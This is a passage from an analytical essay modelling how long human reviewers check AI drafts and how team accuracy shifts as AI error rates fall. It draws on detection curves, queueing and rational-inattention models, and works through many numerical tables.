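Errors that no review can find have the same effect. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) includes them in its detection curve. If 10% of errors are invisible to any check and the rest have a constant hazard rate, with κ = 5 and L = 600, the team error rate is 0.1q + 0.83%. It falls from 2.8% to 1.3% as the AI's error rate, q, falls from 20% to 5%. Failed repairs have a similar effect. In the numerical example of Huang and colleagues, a worker who spots an AI error redoes the task and gets it right only 75% of the time.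 Some AI errors therefore lead to a wrong final output however carefully the worker checks, so an AI that makes fewer errors helps.

The exact shape of the curve matters a good deal. Huang and colleagues mostly use the form d = 1 − 1/(1 + αe), which they describe as a convenient approximation to the exponential curve. Its hazard rate is α/(1 + αe), which falls with effort. If a minute of checking always costs one unit, the stopping condition gives

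T = √(q/(αL)).

An AI with a quarter of the errors then halves the team's error rate, as in the first column of the table, while the exponential curve gives no improvement. Both curves rise steeply and then level off, so a modeller might pick either one for convenience, but the choice determines whether the team benefits in the model.

### Slow starts

The hazard rate rises if the reviewer has to understand the material before they can see what is wrong with it. For example, someone checking a change to a computer program may spend the first few minutes working out what the program is for. The curve d = 1 − exp(−(e/10)²) describes this kind of check. The reviewer finds 1% of errors in the first minute and 63% within ten. The hazard rate is e/50, so the chance of finding an error that remains rises with each minute.

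With L = 600 and a cost of one unit per minute, the formula gives T = 1/(12e). The checking time solves

12qe·exp(−e²/100) = 1,

taking the larger of its two solutions. When the AI is wrong in 20% of cases, the reviewer checks for 19.6 minutes and the team is wrong in 0.42%. At 5%, the reviewer checks for 14.8 minutes and the team is wrong in 0.56%. Just above 2.61%, the figures are 11.2 minutes and 0.74%. The AI now makes almost eight times fewer errors than at the start, and the team makes about 75% more.

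When the AI's error rate falls just below 2.61%, the reviewer stops checking altogether and the team's error rate jumps to 2.6%. From there the team improves along with the AI, but it doesn't regain the accuracy it had with the AI that was wrong in 20% of cases until the AI's error rate falls below 0.42%.

The stopping condition gives no warning of this jump, because it only compares a check with one that is slightly longer or shorter. To find the jump, one has to compare the best check with no check at all. These are the reviewer's expected costs when the AI's error rate is 2.61%:

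| Minutes of checking | Team error rate | Expected minutes lost to errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.61% | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| 4 | 2.23% | 13.4 | 17.4 |
| 8 | 1.38% | 8.3 | 16.3 |
| 11.2 | 0.74% | 4.5 | 15.7 |
| 15 | 0.28% | 1.7 | 16.7 |

Checking for 11.2 minutes and not checking at all are equally good choices. Any check shorter than 11.2 minutes is worse than both, because a short check uses up time before it finds much. If the AI gets any better, not checking becomes the best choice.

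At the switching point, the loss that the check prevents, qL·d, equals the cost of the check, c(e), so the team error rate jumps by q·d = c(e)/L. In the example, that is 11.2/600, or 1.87 percentage points. The same rule applies to the fixed-price cliff, where the reviewer gives up a check that costs C and the team error rate jumps by C/L. The jump is large only when a check has to be long to be worth doing.

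If checking catches few errors at first, a reviewer who has stopped could also find it hard to notice that they should start again. In this example, one minute of checking isn't worth the effort even if the AI is wrong in 15% of cases. A reviewer who only takes a quick look now and then would conclude that checking is a waste of time, even though the benefit of a check of nearly 19 minutes would be several times the effort it took.

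Huang and colleagues used a curve of the same shape to test whether their results depended on assuming that extra effort always brings diminishing returns. With this curve, the best amount of verification jumps from zero to a positive level as a worker gets better at verifying. They found similar jumps when they kept the ordinary curve but made the cost of checking proportional to the square root of effort, so that each extra minute adds less cost than the one before. This happens because, in the formula for T, a cost per minute that falls with effort raises c'/h at short checks, just as a rising hazard rate does.

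### Systematic searches

The hazard rate can also rise without a slow start. A searcher who flies evenly spaced parallel tracks never covers the same ground twice, so each hour of flying covers a larger share of the remaining area. The U.S. Coast Guard compares two versions of this search. In one, an ideal sensor detects everything within a certain distance and nothing beyond it, so the detection curve is a straight line up to 100%. Every minute is then worth as much as the first. If every minute also takes the same effort, the reviewer either completes the sweep or doesn't begin, which produces the fixed-price cliff.

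With the more realistic "inverse cube" sensor, the chance of detection fades with distance. A searcher whose effort equals the whole area finds the object 79% of the time, compared with 63% for the random path. Suppose a reviewer's search follows this curve, one full coverage takes ten minutes and L is 600. The hazard rate more than doubles over those ten minutes. When the AI is wrong in 3.7% of cases, the reviewer spends all ten minutes checking, and the team is wrong in 0.77%. As the AI's error rate falls to 1.7%, the checking time shrinks smoothly to zero and the team's error rate more than doubles, rising without a jump to 1.7%.

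Koopman thought that all real searches lay between the ideal sweep and the random path. The U.S. Coast Guard adds that drifting targets and navigation errors push even a well-planned search towards the random end. If reviewers searched documents the way aircraft search the sea, a better AI would at best leave the team's accuracy unchanged until the checks stopped. But Koopman's range applies to one kind of object, equally likely to be anywhere in the area. It leaves out the mixture of easy and hard errors that makes the hazard rate fall. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961) extended Koopman's solution to detection curves of any form, because the exponential curve seemed realistic for many military uses but had clear drawbacks elsewhere.

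Research on factory inspection offers some evidence about how people decide when to stop checking. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* and its companion paper, *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy*, calculate how fast an inspector should work when time and missed faults both cost money. In *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search*, Drury and Chi (1995) tested a model of this type on ten students who inspected printed circuit boards under different fault rates and costs. The students searched systematically and stopped after one or two complete scans, the best policy under the model. This suggests that people decide how many complete scans to make and don't adjust the length of a check minute by minute.

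When there was only one fault to look for, only the type of fault affected how long the students in Drury and Chi's experiments searched. The fault rate had no effect on its own. Either the best number of scans was the same at every rate they tried, or the students weren't responding to the rate, which would be a problem for every model in which a better AI reduces effort. When there were two faults, four students looked for the easy one first and six looked for both at once. Two people checking the same material can therefore have different detection curves if they look for the faults in a different order.

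The hazard rate of a single check can also fall and then rise. Lijo measured a curve of this shape with an AI reviewer, which began with its best guess and eventually ran out of places where the error could be. With such a curve, improving the AI could help the team at one error rate and harm it at another.

### When later minutes cost more

So far, every minute of checking has been equally demanding. Huang and colleagues assume that later minutes are more demanding, because a reviewer starts with what they can see at a glance and later has to redo calculations, consult outside sources or ask an expert. A reviewer who shortens such a check drops the most demanding minutes first, which helps the team.

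With a constant hazard rate, κ = 5 and L = 600, suppose that after e minutes of checking, each further minute counts as 1 + e/10, so that it counts double after ten minutes. The team error rate becomes 0.83% × (1 + e/10). As the AI's error rate falls from 20% to 5%, the checking time falls from 12.0 to 6.5 minutes and the team error rate falls from 1.8% to 1.4%. If every minute counted the same, the team error rate would not have changed.

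With the same prices, the team error rate in the slow-start example still rises over the same range, but by less. It goes from 1.3% to 1.6%, an increase of 21%, compared with 33% at the constant price. To prevent any increase, the price of a minute would have to grow in proportion to the hazard rate, so in this example it would have to start at zero.

This also explains the losses in Huang and colleagues' model. With their usual detection curves and a price that stays level or rises, a worker who already delegates every task does not become less accurate when the AI improves, so the losses come from workers who switch from doing the task themselves to delegating it. When Huang and colleagues raised the AI's success rate from 65% to 70%, some workers became more valuable to their employer and others less. Those who could lose value were efficient at doing the task by hand but poor at verifying,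 and the improvement led them to delegate the work without checking it.

### Cheaper checks and higher stakes

When the hazard rate h in T = c'/(L·h) is constant, halving the price of a minute of checking or doubling the stakes halves both the team error rate and the checking threshold. In the slow-start example, either change lowers the threshold from 2.61% to 1.31%.

The benefit is largest for an AI that falls between the old threshold and the new one. Suppose the AI in that example is wrong in 2% of cases. When L is 600, the reviewer doesn't check, so the team is also wrong in 2% of cases. When L is 1,200, the reviewer checks for 13.7 minutes and the team is wrong in 0.30% of cases.

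The stopping condition depends on the AI's error rate and the stakes only through their product, qL. If the stakes double whenever the AI's error rate halves, the reviewer checks for just as long as before, and the team's error rate halves too. The same is true if the price of a minute halves instead. So for any detection curve, the team's errors fall in proportion to the AI's if the price of a minute falls as fast as the AI's error rate.

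Another way to make checking easier is to make errors quicker to find, for instance by attaching the source to each figure. Lijo treats this as a reduction in κ. If κ falls from 5 minutes to 2.5 in the paper's example, the threshold and the team error rate fall from 0.85% to 0.42%. The reviewer's checking time can fall or rise. When the AI is wrong in 20% of cases, it falls from 15.8 minutes to 9.6. When the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, it rises from 0.8 minutes to 2.1, because a check that was barely worthwhile has become a good use of time. The total loss, which includes both checking time and the errors that get through, falls in both cases. An organisation that looked only at checking time could mistake the second case for a failure.

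### Reviewers with a queue

For a busy reviewer, the price of a minute depends on how many other drafts are waiting. Bartolucci and Vivo model a team that reviews a stream of AI drafts. Errors that the team misses can come back later as repair work, so they take up the time of the same people. At a glance, the reviewer sees warning signs such as a vague citation or a missing calculation, and estimates the chance q that this particular draft is wrong. The hazard rate is constant, and each unit of review time has a price θ. The reviewer checks only if

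q > θ/(L·h),

and then checks for (1/h)·ln(qLh/θ). This is the same rule as Lijo's, with 1/h in place of κ and a variable price.

The price θ is the cost of the extra waiting that a little more review imposes on everything else in the queue. The average wait is

λS / (2C(C − λM)),

where λ is the number of drafts that arrive per hour, C is the team's capacity, M is the average work per draft including repairs, and S is the average of the square of that work. As λM gets close to C, the team has almost no spare time, the wait grows without limit and review time becomes very expensive. But M itself depends on how long the team reviews. The price and the checking time therefore have to satisfy both equations at once.

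Bartolucci and Vivo solve an example with two streams of drafts that arrive equally often. The second stream contains more drafts with strong warning signs, so its reviewers are busier. As a result, θ is 1.32 in the second stream, compared with 0.43 in the first, and the checking threshold is 32.9% instead of 10.6%. A draft with a 25% chance of being wrong is checked in the first stream but passes unread in the second. With a constant hazard rate, the reviewer stops checking a draft when the remaining chance of an error equals the threshold, so each checked draft in the second stream leaves the team with a 32.9% chance of being wrong, compared with 10.6% in the first.

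The paper's example is meant to show that reviewers check least carefully when the drafts are most dangerous. It also implies that a better AI can improve accuracy by reducing congestion. If the AI improves from the second stream to the first, the queue shortens and the team has more time to check doubtful drafts thoroughly. This benefit adds to the others a better AI brings, provided the number of drafts stays the same.

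A more accurate AI can make the team less accurate if it brings in more drafts. Bartolucci and Vivo expect θ to rise with the arrival rate, as it would for Kuhle's readers when AI makes papers easier to write. They caution that θ may not rise automatically, since shorter checks free up some time, though the errors those checks miss use some of it again. If θ doubles, the chance that a checked draft is still wrong when it leaves the team doubles too, even if the AI has become more accurate. Their model keeps the arrival rate fixed, so it doesn't determine how much extra work a better AI would attract.

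## Rational inattention: when the reviewer chooses what to learn

In the models so far, the reviewer decides how long to check, but the detection curve fixes what each minute of checking reveals. Real reviewers can also choose whether to look mainly for signs that an answer is wrong or for signs that it is right, and whether to settle for a hint or continue until they are nearly sure. In the theory of *rational inattention*, people make these choices as well as possible. They can learn anything, in any amount of detail, but taking in more information requires more effort.

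The economist Christopher Sims introduced the theory in papers of 1998 and 2003, and most early applications were in macroeconomics. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, applied it to choices between a few separate options. A reviewer makes this kind of choice when accepting or overriding an AI's answer to a yes-or-no question. An override corrects the answer if it was wrong but introduces an error if it was right.

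### The price of information

The theory measures a reviewer's uncertainty by its entropy. If the reviewer thinks an answer has a chance q of being wrong, the entropy is

H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

Entropy is zero when the reviewer is sure either way, 0.50 when q is 20%, and at its maximum of 0.69 when q is 50%. The reviewer's effort is λ times the entropy they expect to remove, so λ is high for someone who is tired, rushed or new to the subject.

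In Matějka and McKay's interpretation, the reviewer learns by asking any yes-or-no questions they like, each taking the same effort. The effort the model assigns to learning is then proportional to the number of questions the reviewer expects to need.

A signal here is any source of evidence that points one way more often when the answer is wrong than when it is right, and the reviewer can choose any signal. For example, a quick look might raise suspicion about 70% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones, and the reviewer can choose both percentages. The best signal has at most two results, one that leads the reviewer to accept and one that leads them to override. If two results both led the reviewer to accept, the effort spent telling them apart would be wasted.

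### Why the reviewer's final beliefs stay the same

Let a be the loss from passing an error and b the loss from a wrong override, and write

A = exp(a/λ) and B = exp(b/λ).

After looking, the reviewer accepts at some chance of error x and overrides at some higher chance y. Caplin and Dean (2013), in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, derived a simple condition for the best signal. For each possible truth, the probabilities the reviewer gives it when choosing one action and when choosing the other must be in a fixed ratio, which depends only on the difference in payoff and on λ. For wrong answers and right answers, this gives

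y/x = A and (1 − x)/(1 − y) = B.

Solving the two equations gives

x = (B − 1)/(AB − 1) and y = Ax.

Neither x nor y depends on the AI's error rate q. As long as q lies between x and y, the reviewer ends up with one of the same two beliefs however accurate the AI is. A better AI only changes how often they end up with each.

Caplin and Dean explain this with a graph whose horizontal axis is the chance that the answer is wrong. Each action has a hump-shaped curve. Its height at each belief is the expected payoff from taking that action, plus λ times the entropy that remains, because the reviewer loses payoff only for the entropy they remove. A signal corresponds to two points, one on each curve, and its value is the height at q of the straight line between them, minus λH(q), which the reviewer can't change. The best line rests on top of both curves, touching them at x and y, and it is the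 best line for every q in between.

If q is below x, no signal is worth the effort of acquiring it, and the reviewer accepts everything. So x is also the checking threshold. If q is above y, the reviewer overrides everything without looking.

### Equal losses: accuracy stays flat

Suppose that passing an error and making a wrong override both lose 1. Then A = B, and x simplifies to 1/(1 + A). The reviewer accepts when the chance of an error is 1/(1 + A) and overrides when the chance that the AI was *right* is 1/(1 + A). Every final answer therefore has the same chance of being wrong, and team accuracy is

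exp(1/λ) / (1 + exp(1/λ)).

With λ = 0.4, that is 92.4%. The table shows how the reviewer arrives at the same accuracy with different AIs.

| AI error rate | Wrong answers overridden | Right answers overridden | Entropy removed | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 88% | 4.8% | 0.40 | 92.4% |
| 20% | 68% | 1.4% | 0.23 | 92.4% |
| 10% | 26% | 0.2% | 0.06 | 92.4% |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |

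As the AI improves, the reviewer gives each case less attention, and team accuracy stays flat. Once the AI alone is right more than 92.4% of the time, the reviewer gives no attention at all, and team accuracy rises with the AI's. Team accuracy was also flat for the constant-hazard reviewer, who stopped at the same remaining risk each time.

The fall in the second column follows from Matějka and McKay's main theorem. If the reviewer overrides a share o of all answers, the chance that they override a wrong one is

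d = oA / (oA + 1 − o).

The reviewer leans towards whatever they usually do. When the AI is good, they seldom override it, so they need more persuading to override any particular answer, and they let more of the wrong answers through. They also override fewer right answers, an effect missing from models that count only missed errors. When the AI's error rate falls from 40% to 20%, missed errors rise from 47 to 65 per thousand answers, and overrides of right answers fall from 29 to 11.

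The result depends on the reviewer being free to learn less as the AI improves. In Sims's 2003 version, as Matějka and McKay describe it, people have a fixed capacity for information instead of a penalty per unit. Suppose the reviewer always removes 0.23 units of entropy per answer, the amount in the second row. Team accuracy then rises as the AI improves, because the reviewer still learns the same amount from each answer. It is 83.9% when the AI is wrong in 40% of cases, 92.4% at 20% and 98.1% at 10%.

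### When a wrong override costs more

Now let the two losses differ. Suppose an AI approves payments, and a reviewer can stop any that look fraudulent. Letting a fraudulent payment through causes a loss of 1. Stopping an honest one causes a loss of 2, because the customer leaves. With λ = 0.5, A is e², or about 7.4, and B is e⁴, or about 54.6. The formulas give x = 13.3% and y = 98.4%.

The reviewer stops a payment only when they are almost certain that it is fraudulent, so just 1.6% of stopped payments turn out to be honest. They let payments through on much weaker evidence, and 13.3% of those are fraudulent. Team accuracy is the average accuracy of the two groups, weighted by size. As the AI improves, the reviewer stops fewer payments, so more of the final decisions are to let a payment through, which is the less reliable decision.

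In general, accepted answers are wrong with probability (B − 1)/(AB − 1), and overrides are wrong with probability (A − 1)/(AB − 1). So while the reviewer is still looking, team accuracy falls as the AI improves exactly when B is greater than A, which means that a wrong override is penalized more heavily than a missed error. If a missed error is penalized more heavily, team accuracy rises. The table compares these cases with λ = 0.5.

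| AI alone is right | Both mistakes lose 1 | Wrong override loses 2 | Missed error loses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 88.1% | 90.4% | 93.1% |
| 80% | 88.1% | 87.6% | 95.9% |
| 86.7% | 88.1% | 86.7% | 96.8% |
| 95% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 97.9% |

The team's accuracy in the third column falls gradually, by about 1.4 points for every ten points the AI gains. Once the AI alone is right 86.7% of the time, the reviewer stops looking, and the team is only as accurate as the AI. A team whose AI is right 90% of the time is therefore slightly less accurate than one whose AI is right 60% of the time, and the team doesn't get back to that earlier level, 90.4%, until the AI alone reaches it.

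As in the earlier models, the reviewer gains from the better AI. Their average loss per payment, counting both mistakes and attention, falls from 0.29 in the first row to 0.19 in the second and 0.13 in the third.

The team's overall accuracy can fall only if the reviewer loses more by wrongly overruling the AI than by wrongly agreeing with it, whatever the AI recommends. Suppose the AI recommends blocking half of the payments and approving the other half, and is equally reliable about both. When it recommends blocking, wrongly agreeing stops an honest payment and loses 2, while wrongly overruling it lets a fraud through and loses 1. The team's accuracy on these payments is in the last column of the table, and its accuracy when the AI recommends approval is in the third. The average of the two is 91.7% whether the AI is right 60% or 80% of the time, because the fall for one kind of recommendation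 cancels the rise for the other. If wrongly overruling the AI lost more in both cases, overall accuracy would fall again.

### A machine that reads part of the evidence

*Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, *Management Science*, 2024) uses rational inattention to examine how a machine's input changes a person's decisions. The machine reads one part of the evidence without error and without any effort from the person, who can then study the case further. It doesn't propose an answer for the person to review.

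Each case is either good or bad, and in the basic model a correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one earns nothing. The machine's reading is accurate but incomplete. A negative reading means the case is certainly bad. A positive reading raises the probability that the case is good, but the person still can't be sure.

Their main finding is that this input never makes the person's decisions less accurate overall. The proof uses how the person's accuracy varies with the chance, before they look, that the case is good. With λ = 0.4, accuracy is flat at 92.4% for any starting chance between 7.6% and 92.4%, and it rises in a straight line to 100% on either side. The machine replaces one starting chance with two, a higher one after a positive reading and zero after a negative one, which average to the original chance. Because the curve of accuracy against starting chance is convex, the average accuracy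 at the two new points can't be lower than at the old one.

Particular kinds of error can still become more common. Suppose that 20% of cases are good, and the machine rules out three quarters of the bad ones. That leaves 40% of the cases, and half of those are good. These are the results for a person who finds information fairly cheap and for one who finds it expensive:

| | λ = 0.4, alone | λ = 0.4, with machine | λ = 1, alone | λ = 1, with machine |
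|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.4% | 97.0% | 80.0% | 89.2% |
| Bad cases accepted, per 1,000 | 11 | 15 | 0 | 54 |
| Good cases rejected, per 1,000 | 65 | 15 | 200 | 54 |
| Average cost of attention | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0 | 0.044 |

Both people accept more bad cases with the machine than without it. A positive reading makes a case look better, so they need less evidence to accept it. In Boyacı and colleagues' basic model, the machine rules out bad cases, so it can increase false positives but never makes the person reject more good cases.

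The last row shows their finding on effort. With the machine, the first person uses less attention and the second uses more. Without the machine, the second person rejects every case unread, because a one-in-five chance of a good case doesn't justify the effort of looking. With it, they have fewer cases to consider, but each is as likely to be good as bad, so looking becomes worth the effort. In this example, the machine raises effort whenever λ is above about 0.51. Boyacı and colleagues conclude that accurate input can add to the mental effort of people who are already the most constrained, for instance by time pressure or multitasking. A manager who brought in the machine to relieve an overloaded team might therefore find that the team works harder, though it would also make better decisions.

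Effort is certain to fall if a positive reading from the machine leaves the person with less doubt than they had at the start. Increases in effort come from machines that resolve the easy cases and leave the person with the hard ones.

Boyacı and colleagues show that overall accuracy still can't fall when the machine sometimes gives false readings. They get the same result in a case with three possible answers, where the machine never settles the question by itself. If the machine's reading moves the person's belief but not far enough to stop them looking, accuracy and the rates of both kinds of error stay the same, and only effort falls. For example, a person with λ = 0.4 who starts at 50% is right 92.4% of the time, both without a machine and with one that is right in 80% of cases, but uses little more than half as much attention with the machine.

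The same proof covers replacing one machine with a more informative one, meaning that adding noise to the new machine's readings could recreate the old one's. Higher average accuracy isn't enough. In the earlier example, the old AI was right on 95% of its 600 confident tasks and 60% of its other 400, and the new version was right on 92% and 70%. A reviewer with λ = 0.4 would accept the old AI's confident answers without studying them and study the rest, and the team would be right 94.0% of the time. With the new AI, the reviewer would study every answer, and the team would be right 92.4% of the time. The new AI is more accurate on average, but it no longer has a group of answers more reliable than the reviewer's own judgment.

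### A free choice of signal or a fixed menu

Dell'Acqua proved the opposite, that a more precise AI can lower accuracy, even though the recruiter in that model is also rational, well informed and equally averse to both mistakes. The results differ because Dell'Acqua's recruiter can either make the effort to become completely certain or learn nothing, while a rationally inattentive recruiter can also choose any amount of information in between.

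If a check takes a fixed amount of effort, accuracy drops suddenly at the point where the recruiter stops checking. A recruiter who can choose any signal gathers less and less information as their initial doubt shrinks, so accuracy has no sudden drop. But they never gather enough to be certain, because when effort is proportional to the reduction in entropy, the effort needed for each further reduction in the chance of error grows without limit as that chance approaches zero.

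The next table shows the results of both rules for the AI in Dell'Acqua's model when half of the candidates are good. The third column repeats the earlier results for a perfect check at a price of 0.2, and the fourth is for a recruiter with λ = 0.4.

| AI precision a | AI alone is right | Team with a fixed-price check | Team with a free choice of signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 100% | 92.4% |
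| 1.5 | 64.6% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 96.0% | 93.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 96.3% | 95.4% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 98.8% | 98.6% |

Both columns have the same AI and candidates. The two recruiters are about equally accurate with a good AI and differ mainly when the AI is poor. The fixed-price team has more accuracy to lose because its recruiter could get a perfect answer with little effort.

Boyacı and colleagues make a similar comparison in an appendix, where they replace the free choice of signal with a test that is right 70% of the time, costs 0.1, and can be repeated as often as the person likes. If a case is equally likely to be good or bad, the person runs the test once, follows it, and is right 70% of the time. If a machine first rules out enough bad cases that 60% of the rest are good, the test would gain exactly as much as it costs, and the person skips it. They are then right about 60% of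 the five sixths of cases that remain, and about all of the cases the machine ruled out. Their overall accuracy therefore falls from 70% to 66.7%, even though the machine's information is free and perfectly accurate.

This happens only in a narrow range, where the machine is just good enough that the person stops testing, as with the fixed-price cliff. If the machine's positive reading raised the chance to just under 60%, the person would still run the test, and accuracy would be close to 75%. If it raised the chance to more than 62.5%, accuracy would be above 70% again.

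Boyacı and colleagues don't find a model with this prediction credible, and they give this as a reason to prefer rational inattention. That seems too quick, since the person in the example is better off with the machine, with an average payoff that rises from 0.60 to 0.67 after subtracting the cost of tests. People also often have to choose from a few fixed options, such as a laboratory test, a second opinion or a database lookup, and can't finely adjust how accurate each one is. Which model fits better depends on whether the reviewer can get a slightly less accurate check at a slightly lower cost.

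### Do people behave this way?

*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018) tested the theory in the laboratory. Participants saw a screen of red and blue balls and chose between actions whose payoff depended on how many were red. They knew the odds of each possibility in advance and had no time limit. Anyone willing to count could get every answer right, but many didn't.

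One experiment changed the odds while keeping the payoffs the same. The odds correspond to the AI's error rate, so the experiment directly tests whether people's final beliefs stay fixed, which the flat result depends on. People mostly made good use of what they had learned and showed little sign of ignoring the odds, but their final beliefs fitted the prediction only in some respects.

In another experiment, Dean and Neligh varied the reward for a correct answer. For 81% of participants, they found no significant violation of the general theory, which says only that people weigh the benefits of information against some cost. But people responded less to higher rewards than the entropy model predicts, as Caplin and Dean had already found in a similar task. With λ = 0.4, that model predicts that doubling both losses from 1 to 2 raises team accuracy from 92.4% to 99.3%. An organisation that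 raised the stakes for its reviewers should expect a smaller improvement.

The flat result needs fixed beliefs but not an entropy cost, so this failure doesn't by itself undermine it. *Rationally Inattentive Behavior* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2022) describes a wider class of costs that keep the beliefs fixed, including those of many kinds of step-by-step learning. If such a cost treats right and wrong answers alike and the two losses are equal, team accuracy is again flat, though at a different level. If it is easier to confirm that an answer is wrong than that it is right, the reviewer's overrides will be more reliable than their acceptances, and a better AI will lower team accuracy even with equal losses.

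The last of Dean and Neligh's experiments raises a more serious problem for AI review. If the effort of learning depends only on how much it reduces entropy, then only the odds and the payoffs matter, and telling 51 red balls from 50 should be no harder than telling 60 from 50. Participants found it much harder. If the errors that remain in a better AI's output are mostly slight, each unit of useful information takes more effort to get. If this had the same effect as raising λ from 0.4 to 0.5, team accuracy would fall from 92.4% to 88.1%, even with equal losses and a free choice of signal, unless the AI alone did better than 88.1%.

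## Rare errors, and whether effort rises before it falls

If a reviewer's only choice is how long to check, a more accurate AI never makes a longer check worthwhile, no matter how the chance of catching an error depends on checking time. But people can also do the work themselves or ignore the AI, and with those options, checking can increase before it decreases as the AI becomes more accurate. People also tend to miss rare things, even when they look just as hard.

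### Why a better AI never calls for a longer check

Suppose a reviewer is choosing between a ten-minute check and a twenty-minute one, and the second ten minutes would catch another 15% of errors. A missed error wastes 600 minutes. When the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, the extra check would save an expected 0.10 × 0.15 × 600 = 9 minutes, slightly less than the ten minutes it takes, so the reviewer stops after ten. When the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, the extra check would save only 4.5 minutes.

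The same reasoning applies to any two lengths of check. A lower error rate reduces the benefit of the longer one but not the effort it takes, so a longer check that wasn't worthwhile before still isn't. Lijo's proof uses a theorem that Topkis published in 1978. Under that theorem, if raising one quantity makes extra units of another more valuable, the best amount of the second never falls as the first rises. The theorem doesn't require a smooth curve or diminishing returns, so it also covers the reviewer with a slow start, who gives up an eleven-minute check all at once.

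This result requires the detection curve to stay the same. Suppose the constant-hazard reviewer has stakes of 600 minutes, and the AI's error rate falls from 20% to 15% because it no longer makes obvious mistakes. If the average time needed to find an error rises from 5 minutes to 10, the best checking time rises from 15.9 minutes to 22.0. The reviewer checks for longer because the errors are harder to find, even though there are fewer of them.

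The argument also assumes that a reviewer who doesn't check the output would accept it. In Boyacı and colleagues' model, the overstretched people had been rejecting everything unread, and they worked harder once a machine had narrowed down their cases.

### An AI too poor to be worth checking

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. Checking an AI's draft takes 10 minutes and always reveals an error if there is one, in which case the person redoes the task by hand. An error that gets through wastes 600 minutes. The person has the same three options as the workers in Huang and colleagues' model, with these expected costs in minutes:

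- working by hand: 60
- checking the draft: 10 + 60q
- accepting the draft unchecked: 600q

Checking beats working by hand when q is below 50/60, or 83%. It beats accepting when q is above 10/540, or 1.85%.

| AI error rate | Best choice | Minutes of checking | Minutes of work by hand | Total human minutes | Team error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | work by hand | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 80% | check | 10 | 48 | 58 | 0 |
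| 40% | check | 10 | 24 | 34 | 0 |
| 10% | check | 10 | 6 | 16 | 0 |
| 2% | check | 10 | 1.2 | 11.2 | 0 |
| 1% | accept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |

As the AI improves, checking time rises from 0 to 10 minutes and then falls back to 0, while total human time only falls. If working by hand counts as effort, the earlier argument still holds, because the time the person commits before knowing whether the draft is wrong falls from 60 minutes to 10 and then to 0.

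Someone who compared only the time people spent checking a very poor AI and a fairly good one would conclude that better AI makes people check more. Dell'Acqua measured the time recruiters spent with a weaker and a stronger AI. To interpret such a comparison, one has to know whether the weaker AI was good enough for people to use at all.

In this example, the rise in checking doesn't make the team more accurate, because the person never makes a mistake when working by hand. Suppose instead that 2% of work done by hand is wrong. The thresholds change only slightly, to 86% and 1.89%. While the person is checking, the result is wrong only if both the AI and the person redoing the task make a mistake, so the team's error rate is 0.02q, where q is the AI's error rate. The team's error rate falls from 2% with no AI to 1% when the AI is wrong half the time and 0.2% when it is wrong 10% of the time.

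When the AI's error rate drops below 1.89% and the person stops checking its work, the team's error rate jumps from 0.04% to 1.89%. The team is then slightly more accurate than the person would be without an AI, but it makes about fifty times as many errors as it did with a slightly less accurate AI.

### An alarm too unreliable to be worth checking

Effort can also rise before it falls when an AI is used to detect something rare. Suppose 1% of cases have a certain condition, such as a disease or a machine fault. The AI raises an alarm when it classifies a case as having the condition. Its accuracy, a, is the same for cases with and without the condition. The reviewer loses 1 point for a wrong final decision in either direction and 0.1 points for each check, which always gives the right answer.

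The reviewer never checks a case without an alarm, because its chance of having the condition is below 1%. After an alarm, the odds that the condition is present are

a/(1 − a) × 1/99.

A check is worthwhile if the chance that the condition is present is between 10% and 90%, which means odds between 1/9 and 9. So a/(1 − a) must lie between 11 and 891, and the reviewer checks alarms only when the AI's accuracy is between 91.7% and 99.89%. Below that range, so many alarms are false that the reviewer does best to ignore them all. Above it, acting on every alarm without checking is best. The table gives the results for 100,000 cases, of which 1,000 have the condition.

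| AI accuracy | Alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Best response to an alarm | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,800 | 8% | ignore | 1,000 |
| 95% | 5,900 | 16% | check | 50 |
| 99% | 1,980 | 50% | check | 10 |
| 99.8% | 1,196 | 83% | check | 2 |
| 99.9% | 1,098 | 91% | act unchecked | 100 |
| 99.99% | 1,010 | 99% | act unchecked | 10 |

At an accuracy of 91.7%, the number of checks jumps from zero to about 9,170. It then falls gradually to 1,110 as false alarms become rarer, and drops to zero at 99.89%.

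At that upper limit, the team error rate jumps from 0.0011% to 0.11%. While the reviewer checks alarms, the team's only errors are the real cases the AI missed, which make up 1% of the AI's errors. Once the checks stop, all of the AI's errors get through, so the team makes a hundred times as many. The AI would have to be right 99.9989% of the time for the team to be as accurate as it was just before the jump. As at the earlier cliffs, the reviewer is no worse off after stopping, because the effort saved on 1,110 checks equals the harm from the 111 false alarms they would have caught.

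An imperfect check again makes the jump smaller. If a check gives the right answer 95% of the time, the reviewer checks alarms when the AI's accuracy is between 94.6% and 99.82%. Above that range the reviewer stops checking them, and the team error rate jumps from 0.06% to 0.18%, a threefold rise rather than a hundredfold one.

The initial rise in effort depends on how bad it is to miss a case. If missing the condition is ten times as bad as acting on a false alarm, an alarm is worth checking whenever the chance that it is real exceeds 1%. Any alarm that does better than chance meets this threshold, so the reviewer checks from the start. Ignoring the AI may therefore never be the best choice when it looks for cancers, but it may be at first when the AI flags trivial faults.

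With equal losses, the rarer the condition, the more accurate the AI must be before the reviewer starts checking its alarms, and before the reviewer stops. At a prevalence of 10%, the reviewer checks alarms as soon as the AI is better than chance and stops when its accuracy reaches 98.8%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the reviewer starts checking at an accuracy of 99.1% and stops at 99.989%.

### Rare conditions and rare errors

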